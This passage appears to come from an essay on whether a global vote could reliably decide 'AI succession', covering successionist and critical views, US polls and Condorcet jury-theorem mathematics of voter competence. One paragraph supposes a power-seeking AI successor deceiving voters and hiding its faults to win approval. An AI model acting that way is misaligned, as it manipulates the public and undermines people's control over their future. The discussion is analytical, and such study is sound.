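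4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI systems or AI-augmented humans, and he welcomes this. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he writes that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

If the four steps are true, they show that succession will come, not that it would be right. They would also make a vote nearly pointless, since a world with no common authority could not enforce a refusal. Patel accepted all four steps but thought they left the important question open, because succession could lead to many different futures. Sutton had said that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which made him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s still had good reason to ask what kind of change would come. He also did not think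 kinship settles much, because Nazis were human, and people who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would not want to hand over power to them.

Dan Faggella, who founded the research company Emerj, defends only a "worthy successor" to humanity, one more capable and intelligent than humans (TechTarget, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). The journalist Robert Wright's (2026) interview with him covered whether it matters that an AI is sentient and which succession scenarios to avoid. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. Someone who holds this view can still think that most possible successions would be terrible, and vote against them.

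Other supporters compare humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main software. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He did not say in the post what would happen to the humans. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

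### What the critics object to

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) has little to say to people who welcome human extinction. She mostly criticizes a milder proposal, handover, in which people survive but let AI direct their future, and asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that its aims matched theirs. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this. If she is right, a vote held after such a determination would not help much, because voters would be relying on it.

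The critic Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term hides the fact that many people in Silicon Valley want to replace the present human species, though not with separate AI systems. They would prefer transformed humans who merge with machines or upload their minds to computers.

A ballot would need to make these distinctions. A handover changes who directs the future but leaves people living in it, so it is only part of succession. Uploading might count as replacement or as survival, depending on whether an uploaded person is still the same person. If the ballot used only the words "AI succession", a supporter of uploading might vote yes and get successors with nothing human in them. Sutton spoke of "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as one possible outcome of his argument, so even a voter who had read him closely would need to know which outcome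 the ballot proposed.

The broadest opposition comes from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), whose endorsers range from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. It calls advocates of altering or replacing humanity "an influential fringe". Shapiro no longer agrees with that fringe but still finds its arguments compelling. He sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. Superior ability is not enough to make a successor worthy, however, since a system could outperform people at every task without enjoying anything.

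### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public directly whether it would accept being replaced by AI. The closest questions are about control, legal status and the pace of development, and they come from surveys of Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population.

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a February 2026 online survey of 1,004 likely voters. In June, Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for The Center Square, a news service, according to The Lion's *Poll* (2026). In September, Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico*, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

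| Source | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | AI stays under human control, and people decide what to delegate and can stop it; or AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% control, 11% independence |
| The Lion | Humans always treat AI as a tool that they control; or advanced AI eventually becomes eligible for legal rights or personhood | 77% tool, 11% rights, 12% not sure |
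| Blaze Media | Pause AI development to reduce risks; or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against replacing humans, and its wording favours its own side. In one statement people kept the ability to stop AI systems, and in the other they gave it up in return for only speed and scale. Few people would choose the second unless they already trusted AI. But The Center Square's more neutral question produced the same percentages.

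Neither question describes a successor that is wiser, kinder or happier than people are, and a sympathetic description might win more support. But many of the 11 per cent who would give AI more independence, or legal rights, would surely not want it to replace humanity. So 11 per cent may well be more than the share of Americans who would approve of succession today. Excluding the undecided raises the figure to 12.5 per cent.

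Americans also tend to see the end of humanity as a danger of AI rather than a possible benefit. In the *Politico* survey, 17 per cent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In an October survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, a third said the growth of AI carried a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Commenting on the *Politico* results, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warns against assuming that "majority opinion is a good proxy for reality". The same warning applies to large majorities in favour of human control.

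### Competence that depends on the answer

Suppose that succession is either right or wrong, and that nobody knows which. Let a voter's approval rate, the probability of voting for succession, be $a_1$ if succession is right and $a_0$ if it is wrong. The voter's competence, the probability of voting correctly, is then $a_1$ if succession is right and $1-a_0$ if it is wrong.

Someone who refuses 90 per cent of the time, whatever the facts, has a competence of 0.9 if succession is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. Anyone who calls such a voter reliable has already decided that succession is wrong. The two possible competences add up to

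$$a_1+(1-a_0)=1+(a_1-a_0)$$

so their average exceeds one half only if approval is higher when succession is right than when it is wrong. Even then, one of them can be below one half, and it is enough for a large electorate to fail in that case:

| Approval if right | Approval if wrong | Competence if right | Competence if wrong | Choice of a very large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Refuses either way |
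| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Refuses either way |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Approves either way |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Correct either way |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Wrong either way |

The voters in the second row are quite good at telling the two cases apart, since they are four and a half times as likely to approve of succession when it is right as when it is wrong. But a majority still refuses in both cases, so their discernment changes only the size of the majority. The electorate gets both cases right only if approval is above one half when succession is right and below one half when it is wrong.

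If Americans' answers about control and rights carried over to a vote on succession, and did not depend on whether succession was right, approval would be 0.125. Competence would be 0.875 if succession is wrong and 0.125 if it is right. A very large electorate would refuse, so the probability that it decided correctly would equal the probability that refusing is right. That probability is 0.95 for someone who gives succession a 5 per cent chance of being right, and 0.4 for someone who gives it a 60 per cent chance.

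These voters' average competence is already below one half if succession is right. If succession is wrong, their competence would fall below one half only if something raised their approval of succession above one half. The reasons for expecting low competence matter mainly because they affect the approval rates in these two cases, and they do not all shift approval in the same direction.

### Reasons to expect competence below one half

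Voters have no past cases to learn from. A person voting on a tax has lived under other taxes, but nobody has lived through a succession. Sutton compared humans to the Neanderthals, who gave way to *Homo sapiens*, but we have no record of whether the Neanderthals thought this was for the best. The vote itself would not teach people much either, because approval would leave no humans to judge the result, or none with the power to act on it, and after a refusal nobody would see the future that had been turned down.

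Inexperience alone would only leave voters guessing, but people also have a strong interest in the outcome, and inexperience leaves the resulting bias uncorrected. Almost nobody wants to disappear or wants their children to. This lowers approval whether or not the successors would be better, so it makes voters more likely to be right if succession is wrong and less likely if it is right. A judge with as much at stake would have to withdraw from the case, but humanity has no neutral judge to take its place.

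Sutton pointed out that people who think the current situation is good are more suspicious of change than people who think it is bad. Someone's satisfaction with life today is weak evidence of what AI successors would be like, although it is relevant to judging what succession would replace. Personal benefits could make voters more favourable to AI. In the ABC survey, 50 per cent said that AI was good for them, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. If people voted according to what AI does for them, approval would be higher than their judgement of its wider effects would justify.

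Voters might also decide based on whether they see the successors as descendants or rivals. Hanson expects people to be indulgent towards descendants and wary of rivals. Sutton says we can choose whether to be proud of AI systems as offspring or horrified by them as strangers. If a campaign could switch people's attitudes by changing a word, their votes would depend on the word rather than on the systems. The approval rate would then be the same whether succession was right or wrong, so the electorate would be wrong in one of the two cases.

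Some of the evidence voters would rely on is also misleading. People usually infer others' thoughts and feelings from what they say, which works well with other humans. But a language model learns from human writing, so it can describe joy or grief fluently whether or not it feels anything. Voters who judged successors by their conversation could approve of systems with no inner life. Conversely, companies might train a system that does have feelings to deny them. The Future of Life Institute's survey found that 78 per cent want AI not to claim experiences that it does not have. That rule makes sense, but companies would need to know which experiences a system has, and if they wrongly decided it had none, voters would hear a false denial.

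Few Americans currently seem to be deceived by AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 20.2 per cent think generative AI can distinguish right from wrong, 25.6 per cent think it can distinguish true from false, and 22.3 per cent think it makes the right decisions without human supervision. Such doubts lower approval of any AI successor, good or bad, and might persist after they stop being justified if systems improve faster than people's opinion of them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) argues that how people perceive digital minds will ultimately affect the "existential trajectory of the human species".

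People with a stake in the outcome would try to sway the vote. According to Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman are among the AI billionaires who have already put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 US midterm elections, to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. They are not campaigning to replace humanity with AI, and their spending has not made AI popular. In the poll Birnbaum describes, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

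In a vote on succession, the proposed successors could themselves persuade voters. This would be more dangerous than an ordinary lopsided campaign, because bad candidates may campaign harder than good ones. A successor that cared about people would presumably tell voters about its faults and the reasons to refuse. One that wanted power could hide both, and listeners in the persuasion experiments barely noticed when an AI system made false claims. Bad successors could then win more approval than good ones, as in the last row of the table, and voters' average competence would be below one half whether the successor was good or bad. Forbidding AI systems to campaign would reduce this danger but not remove it, since people would still have talked to such systems for years before the vote.

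Finally, the number of lives at stake is too large for intuition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated humanity's potential future at 10¹⁶ human lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now, and AI successors might be more numerous still. Few people feel a million times more strongly about 10¹⁶ lives than about eight billion. Voters who cannot take in the difference will decide on other grounds, such as the fate of their own families. They will miss the main reason to approve if succession is right because of the quality and number of future lives. If it is wrong because it would prevent 10¹⁶ good human lives, they will miss the main reason to refuse but will probably refuse anyway out of concern for their families.

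### Reasons to expect competence above one half

Refusing may be both right and easy. Most possible successors would presumably be worse than humans, just as most possible changes to a working machine would break it. If one proposed succession in a hundred were right, voters who refused every time would be right about the other ninety-nine without understanding anything about AI. Confusing arguments could hardly lower their competence as long as they kept voting no. But, like the panel judging a very specific temperature forecast, they would be certain to reject the one proposal that deserved approval.

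That success rate is relevant to someone who does not know which proposal is on the ballot, but proposals would not reach a worldwide vote at random. If serious people had spent years designing and testing a successor, the chance that it was worthy would be higher than one in a hundred, and always refusing would be right less often than it was on weaker proposals.

Voters also know one side of the comparison unusually well. To compare a human future with an AI future, they need some idea of what human life is worth, and every voter has lived a human life. Teslo appeals to this knowledge when she addresses parents who look into their children's eyes and want them to have a future. Machine learning experts have no more of this knowledge than anyone else. The typical voter can lack nearly all the facts relevant to a question of monetary policy, but lacks only some of those relevant here.

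The facts voters lack might still decide the matter. Someone could know exactly how good human life is without knowing whether something else would be better. People also know human life best as it is now, with its illnesses and wars, while succession would replace a human future that might be much better or much worse. Familiarity with human life could therefore mislead voters in either direction, although it does make them less likely to approve of something that plainly lacks everything they value.

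Many people doubt that the question has an answer independent of what humans want. Sutton asked Patel whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on, and Patel thought not. If succession is right only when it serves human purposes, a population that overwhelmingly dislikes the idea is probably right to refuse. It could still be mistaken, because people can misjudge what would serve their purposes. A parent might vote no out of fear that AI systems would be cruel to people during the transition, when in fact the systems would treat everyone well and then inherit the Earth from the last generation. Nobody has tested whether such a parent would change their mind after learning this.

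Sutton's own remarks suggest a stricter condition. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If succession is right only when people consent to it, refusing it could never be wrong, because the refusal itself would make succession wrong. A large electorate could still be wrong to approve it, if voters consented because of a false belief about their successors.

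The jury theorem does not apply to that version of the question, because the vote itself would help determine the answer. It applies again if officials ask whether succession would be good if people agreed to it. People could then be wrong to refuse, just as someone can be wrong to turn down a good offer that nobody had a right to force on them. A majority vote would also fall short of Sutton's condition, because if 51 per cent approved, succession would be imposed on the other 49 per cent.

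### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A wrongful refusal would keep humans in charge when succession would have been better, but voters could reverse it by holding another vote. A wrongful approval would replace humanity with successors that make the future worse, and once the succession was complete, no human voters would be left to reverse it. Voters could perhaps reverse a handover of control to AI, but only if the AI systems in charge let them.

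This difference affects how a sensible person should vote. Let *A* be the loss from a wrongful approval, *R* the loss from a wrongful refusal, and *p* the voter's probability that succession is right. Approving has an expected loss of $(1-p)A$ and refusing has an expected loss of $pR$, so the voter should approve only if

$$p>\frac{A}{A+R}$$

If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a voter should approve only when more than 90 per cent sure that replacing humanity is right. A voter who is 80 per cent sure should still refuse. If everyone is 80 per cent sure and replacing humanity is in fact right, every vote is wrong and competence is zero, although nobody was biased, deceived or careless. Competence measures how often voters are right, regardless of how bad their mistakes are. Competence below one half is therefore worth tolerating if it comes from caution about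 an irreversible decision, since voters who refuse can reconsider when they know more.

The ratio could be much larger than nine. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and each year matters equally, postponing a good succession by a century loses one ten-millionth of its value. A bad succession could lose everything that humans would have done over those billion years.

Refusal can also do harm, some of it permanent. Sutton argues that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If the systems can suffer, a later vote would not undo what they had suffered in the meantime. A war or an epidemic could end human civilisation before it voted again. A ban meant to be temporary could become permanent if governments wrote it into treaties that no one could amend. Each of these raises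 *R* and lowers the confidence at which a voter should approve.

Repeated votes make a wrongful approval more likely, because officials can ask again after a refusal but one approval ends the series. Suppose that each vote has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad successor, because a campaign or a false belief might mislead the public at the time. If these chances are independent, the probability of a wrongful approval within fifty votes is 0.64. The ability to reverse a refusal is therefore valuable only if voters learn something between votes, or if officials do not hold votes too often.

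Some middle courses would make both errors less serious. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a forum post about successionism, imagined a forest with plenty of wildlife and nothing that bites people. The commenter would be delighted for such a forest to exist and would let it replace many existing forests, but not all, because variety has value. By the same reasoning, people could approve of AI civilisations elsewhere while keeping the Earth, or part of it, for humans. If the AI civilisations turned out badly, something would be left. This works only if the AI civilisations respect the boundary. Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power, is a reason to doubt that they would.

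Given current opinion, voters look much less likely to wrongly approve succession than to wrongly refuse it. Approval would have to rise from about 12.5 per cent to more than half. In the persuasion experiments, 48 per cent of people who opposed a position supported it after a conversation with an AI system. Even at that rate, nearly nine in ten opponents of succession would need such a conversation shortly before the vote. The rate would probably be lower, because people care more about the survival of humanity than about the policy issues in those experiments.

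Opinion can change a lot within a few years, however. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the difference suggests people's views depend partly on whom they listen to. If support for succession grew that fast across the whole electorate, it would reach a majority in about six years. Young people start closer to one half, with 21 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 in favour of eventual rights or personhood for AI, compared with 11 per cent overall.

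An ideology could also spread without much regard for evidence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that support for succession has gradually grown, and mentions a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, that would worship an AI. The religion did not last, but the paper warns that a movement urging humanity to let AI set its goals could soon gain support. Followers of such a movement would approve of succession whether or not it was right.

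The timing of the vote matters as much as these trends. Governments that can choose when to hold a referendum tend to wait until they expect to win, and supporters of succession would have every reason to do the same. They would call a vote when polls showed a majority, perhaps after years of friendly AI companions and a well-funded campaign, rather than at 12.5 per cent support. Today's polls are therefore a poor guide to approval on the day of an actual vote. If supporters chose the timing, the electorate would probably approve, and the error to fear would be a mistaken approval, which nobody could reverse.

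## Why the votes themselves cannot show which side of one half voters are on

In a large electorate of independent voters, the share of votes for the correct option is very close to average competence. Goodin and Estlund use this fact to infer average competence from the vote share. If 60 per cent vote for one option and 40 per cent for the other, average competence must be about 0.6 or about 0.4. To choose between these two values, someone would have to know which option is correct, and the vote was supposed to find that out.

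### Two explanations for every result

Suppose that *k* of *n* voters choose option A and the rest choose B. If A is correct and every voter has a competence of *p*, each votes for A with probability *p*, and the probability of this result is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If B is instead correct and every voter has a competence of 1 − *p*, each votes for B with probability 1 − *p* and so still votes for A with probability *p*. A 60 per cent vote for A is therefore exactly as likely from voters with competence above one half when A is right as from voters equally far below one half when B is right.

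Neither counting more votes nor breaking them down by age or district shows which side of one half voters are on. Even if voters have different competences, every possible list of votes keeps the same probability when the correct option is swapped and each voter's $p_i$ is replaced with $1-p_i$. Goodin and Estlund think a breakdown can still expose bias. They imagine a racially charged issue on which 90 per cent of voters back one option, in an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black. An observer would suspect that the votes followed race rather than the merits of the case. That is a good reason to distrust the majority, but it does not show whether the majority was right.

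What an observer should conclude from a vote therefore depends on what they believed about competence beforehand. Let *f*(*p*) stand for how plausible a competence of *p* seemed before the vote (formally, a probability density), and suppose that A and B seemed equally likely to be correct. The probabilities of the result if A is correct and if B is correct are

$$\binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}f(p)\,dp\quad\text{and}\quad\binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}f(1-p)\,dp$$

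If the observer thought a competence of 0.7 as plausible as 0.3, 0.9 as plausible as 0.1, and so on, then *f*(*p*) = *f*(1 − *p*) for every *p*. The votes are then equally probable whether A or B is correct. A and B therefore remain equally likely to be correct after the vote, both for a 51 to 49 result and for a unanimous one.

In a very large electorate, only the competences that match the actual result matter. If A receives a share *s* of the votes, then

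$$\Pr(\text{A is correct})=\frac{f(s)}{f(s)+f(1-s)}$$

A 60 per cent vote for A makes A more likely to be correct only to the extent that a competence of 0.6 seemed more plausible than 0.4 before the vote.

This formula assumes that voters are equally good at recognising A and B when each is correct. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2002) drops that assumption, and the votes can then be more informative. Suppose each of 20 jurors votes "guilty" with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent, and 11 of them vote "guilty". A guilty defendant would have received about 18 guilty votes and an innocent one about eight. If guilt and innocence seemed equally likely at first, the odds are now more than a thousand to one that he is innocent. Such a small majority for conviction is therefore strong evidence that the majority is wrong.

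An observer can draw this conclusion only if they already know both rates. For AI succession, the corresponding rates are the two approval rates from the previous section, and nobody knows either. If the two rates are equal, the vote is no evidence about whether succession is right.

Asking voters how sure they are does not remove the ambiguity either. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, compare two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). They construct a model in which ideally rational people answer both:

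| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before private evidence | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who would vote "yes" if "yes" were correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share who would vote "yes" if "no" were correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those voting "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those voting "no" | 5/6 | 5/6 |

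The last three rows contain everything that a poll of votes and confidence would record, and they are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only these figures can give the right answer to both. Prelec and colleagues avoid this problem by also asking people to predict how others will vote, which is information that is not on a ballot.

### The most confidence a vote can give

If an observer knows that competence is 0.6, a few extra votes for one side are strong evidence. List attributes to Condorcet a formula for the probability that the majority is right, given voters of known competence *p* and a majority that is ahead by *m* votes:

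$$\frac{p^m}{p^m+(1-p)^m}$$

The formula uses the size of the lead, not the number of voters or the percentage split. By this formula, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because a lead of 14 is larger than a lead of 12.

Now suppose the observer is only 90 per cent confident that competence is 0.6 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.4. If it is 0.4, the same lead is equally strong evidence for the losing side. Writing *L* for the value of Condorcet's formula at 0.6, the probability that the majority is right becomes 0.9*L* + 0.1(1 − *L*):

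| Lead in votes | Competence known to be 0.6 | 90% confident that it is 0.6, otherwise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.807 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.886 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.8998 |
| Millions | 1 | 0.9 |

A lead of 20 votes already gives almost as much confidence as any larger lead could. Goodin and Estlund write that the jury theorem in effect amounts to the question of how 10,000 people can be wrong, when that is the size of the lead. Here the probability that they are wrong is 0.1, and it is the same for a lead of ten million.

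The limit is 90 per cent because the observer knew before the vote that a huge electorate would split about 60 to 40, but not which option would get the 60 per cent. Learning that it was A gives them no evidence about whether competence is 0.6 or 0.4. They are therefore still 90 per cent confident that it is 0.6, and the winner is right exactly when it is 0.6.

An observer who thought one option more likely to be correct before the vote can end up more or less confident in the winner. List points out that Condorcet's formula leaves out this prior probability. Suppose someone gives A only a 5 per cent chance of being correct and A wins. Either A is correct and competence is 0.6, with prior probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or B is correct and competence is 0.4, with prior probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The probability that A is correct is then 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32. If B wins instead, the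 same calculation gives a probability of 0.994 that B is correct.

So someone who was fairly sure that succession was wrong, and then saw a large electorate approve it, should conclude that the voters were probably misled, while someone who was fairly sure it was right should conclude that they had judged well. They would draw opposite conclusions about the voters' competence from the same count because they held different opinions before the vote.

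### Whether a landslide should be more convincing

Goodin and Estlund try to explain why a 70 to 30 vote seems more persuasive than a 51 to 49 vote, even though the jury theorem treats both as nearly conclusive in a large electorate. They suggest that people follow a "principle of charity" and assume that their fellow citizens are more likely to be right than wrong, unless they have a special reason for suspicion. A charitable person finds it hard to believe that voters are right only 30 per cent of the time, but easy to believe that they are right 49.9 per cent of the time. In the terms used above, *f*(0.7) is many times larger than *f*(0.3), while *f*(0.501) and *f*(0.499) are about equal, so the larger majority is more convincing.

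Charity does not support that view when the voters may share a source of error. A campaign that reaches everybody, or a prejudice that everybody learned at school, can produce a landslide. If misled electorates tend to be badly misled, *f*(0.02) may be as large as *f*(0.98). Goodin and Estlund themselves find neither 0.02 nor 0.98 credible for the Senate's 98 to 2 vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution.

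Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate how a small chance of shared error affects unanimous evidence. Their main example is a police line-up in which a witness identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.52 and an innocent one with probability 0.133. But in one line-up in a hundred, something about the procedure draws attention to the suspect, and each witness then picks the suspect with probability 0.9, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely initially, the probability of guilt is 0.94 after three unanimous identifications, and no number of them raises it to 0.95. After ten, it falls to 0.59, because ten identifications in a row are much more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one.

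Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant of a capital crime if its judges unanimously found him guilty.

In the line-up model, the failure makes the witnesses uninformative, so an observer who is sure it has happened returns to a probability of one half. On a misleading question, votes lean towards the wrong option, so an observer who is sure the question is misleading should favour the minority. Whether a landslide on AI succession should reassure anyone therefore depends on whether competent or misled electorates are more likely to produce landslides, which observers cannot learn from the landslide itself.

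### Many questions and no answer key

One might hope that voters' answers to many questions would reveal more than their answers to one. If two people are often right, they should often agree. Two independent voters with a competence of *p* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If two voters vote independently and each has a 0.7 chance of being right, the chance that they agree is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If each has a 0.3 chance of being right, it is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Agreement above 50 per cent therefore shows how far competence is from one half, but not whether it is above or below.

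With three judges of unequal ability, agreement rates are enough to work out each judge's distance from one half. Write $c_i$ for $2p_i-1$, which is positive for a judge above one half and negative for one below. How often judges 1 and 2 agree, minus how often they disagree, equals $c_1c_2$. Suppose three doctors classify hundreds of X-rays as showing a fracture or not. The first agrees with the second on 62 per cent and with the third on 56 per cent, and the second agrees with the third on 54 per cent. The differences between agreement and disagreement are then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, so

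$$c_1^2=\frac{0.24\times0.12}{0.08}=0.36$$

and $c_1$ is either 0.6 or −0.6. In the first case the doctors have competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and in the second they have competences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Nothing in the X-ray classifications can separate the two cases. If some judges are above one half and others below, their disagreements sort them into two camps, like the two parties in Estlund's Congress, without showing which camp is usually right.

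Statisticians grade judges in this way when nobody has an answer key. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used method for estimating the error rates of observers, such as doctors assessing the same patients. The method starts with a guess at the correct answers, typically the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rates as if those answers were correct, revises the answers by giving more weight to reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. For two-way questions, a second solution always fits the data equally well, with every answer reversed and every observer's error rates changed to match. Starting from the majority's answers normally produces the solution in which the majority is mostly right, and users accept it because they assume that most judges beat chance.

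Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists use to infer a community's beliefs from its members' answers, makes a similar assumption in its basic model. Each person either knows the answer to a question or guesses, so nobody's competence can fall below one half. Someone who knows 30 per cent of the answers and otherwise tosses a coin, for example, has a competence of 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. The assumption makes sense for anthropologists because they want to find out what the community believes, so a belief that all its members share counts as correct even if it is false.

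For trained doctors, the assumption that most judges beat chance has some support from outside the data. Knowing that one doctor is above one half would be enough to determine which side of one half all three doctors in the example are on. For an electorate facing an unfamiliar question, assuming that most voters beat chance means assuming that the majority is right.

Competence also varies from question to question. Imagine a hundred referendums that all split 70 to 30. If competence is the same in all of them, the majority was either always right or always wrong, so only two answer keys are possible, and anyone who learned the correct answer to one referendum would know the rest. But if competence can be 0.7 on some questions and 0.3 on others, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys. Two voters agree 58 per cent of the time under every key, so their rate of agreement cannot show which key is correct.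 Knowing that most voters beat chance on most questions would not identify the exceptions. Officials could learn more by testing voters on questions with known answers, as the next section discusses.

### Learning competence from the vote

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use votes to help estimate competence. They compare two juries, one that convicts by 10 to 0 and another that convicts by 56 to 44. Under Condorcet's formula, the second verdict is more reliable because its margin is 12 votes rather than 10. They find this hard to accept because a close vote in a large jury suggests that the case is difficult and that competence on it is low, while a unanimous vote suggests that the case is clear.

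So they begin by treating every competence between one half and 1 as equally plausible, and then update on the votes. The probability that the defendant is guilty is then 0.9995 for the unanimous jury and 0.8839 for the divided one. As the jury grows, this probability falls towards one half if the lead stays the same and rises towards 1 if the percentage split stays the same. It therefore depends on the size of the majority relative to the jury, which does not appear in Condorcet's formula.

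Their starting assumption excludes every competence below one half, so the model can be used only to estimate how far above one half the jurors are. If every competence from 0 to 1 is instead equally plausible, the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 for both juries. If an observer puts 90 per cent of the probability above one half and 10 per cent below, spread evenly within each half, the probability of guilt is 0.8996 for the unanimous jury and 0.807 for the divided one. Both are below 90 per cent, as they would be for a jury of any size.

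Romeijn and Atkinson use the same symmetry to simplify their mathematics. They represent the case of an innocent defendant and jurors with a competence of 0.7 as a 0.3 chance that each juror votes "guilty". Their calculation then has only one unknown, the chance that a juror votes "guilty", and the defendant is guilty if that chance exceeds one half. This works only because they assume that no juror's competence is below one half.

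### Separate competences or a shared one

Romaniega Sancho's model, introduced earlier, instead makes an assumption about competence before any votes are seen. It draws each voter's competence separately around a mean of one half, and the jury theorem's conclusion then holds with probability zero.

The proof of Romaniega Sancho uses the condition of Berend and Paroush, in the form

$$Q_n=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n p_i-\frac n2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

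Except in special cases where most voters are certain to be right, the majority becomes reliable only if $Q_n$ grows without limit. If each voter's competence is drawn independently from a distribution with mean one half, the typical size of the numerator grows at the same rate as the denominator, so $Q_n$ keeps varying around zero. If that distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, the typical size of $Q_n$ is about 0.7, and in roughly two electorates out of three the majority's chance of being right lies between 0.24 and 0.76.

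About a tenth of the voters in such an electorate have a competence above 0.9. They do not produce a miracle of aggregation, because about as many voters have a competence below 0.1.

Because a mean slightly above or below one half would make the majority almost surely right or almost surely wrong, Romaniega Sancho calls the jury theorem a "double-edged sword". He concludes that anyone who invokes it needs particular evidence of the voters' competence, or else a different voting rule. (He proposes weighted votes, which a later section covers.)

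He defends the mean of one half as the fair starting point for someone with no evidence either way. But such a person does not know that the mean is one half, and that doubt applies to all the voters at once, as in his other model, where they share one unknown competence and a large electorate is right with probability one half. With separate draws around one half, the majority is always unreliable, whereas with a shared competence it is almost always either nearly certain to be right or nearly certain to be wrong, and nobody knows which.

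Actual results favour the shared model. If each voter's competence were drawn separately from a distribution with a mean of one half, the share of votes for the correct option in an electorate of 100 million would typically be within 0.005 percentage points of one half, and every national referendum would be almost a tie. With a mean of 0.55, the correct option would get 55 per cent every time. Real margins differ widely, so Goodin and Estlund infer that competence must vary from issue to issue, to the extent that people vote for what they believe to be true. That variation has to come from something that affects millions of voters at once, such as the evidence available on an issue or the campaigns about it, because purely individual differences average out.

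In a realistic model, each voter's competence would depend partly on the question and partly on the person. In an electorate of millions, the personal differences almost average out, leaving the competence typical of that question. The even spread from 0 to 1 is only a convenient assumption about that typical competence. Someone who knew that the public usually judges similar questions well might reasonably put 80 per cent of the probability above one half. After the vote, their confidence in the winner could be higher or lower than 80 per cent, depending on how plausible the split was for good voters and for misled ones. Averaged over all the splits they thought possible, it would still be 80 per cent.

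## Tests of competence made before a vote

The vote count cannot show whether voters' average competence is above or below one half, so officials who want to know need other evidence, preferably before anyone votes. Researchers have developed several tests that might help, mostly in work on quizzes, medical diagnosis and opinion polls. A vote on AI succession would be harder to test than any of these, because it has no precedent and perhaps nobody could check the answer afterwards.

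### Past questions with known answers

The simplest test is for officials to collect past questions of the same kind whose answers are now known, and count how often the majority chose correctly. If it was right on 16 of 20, the obvious estimate is an 80 per cent chance that the next question is not misleading. With only 20 questions, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent.

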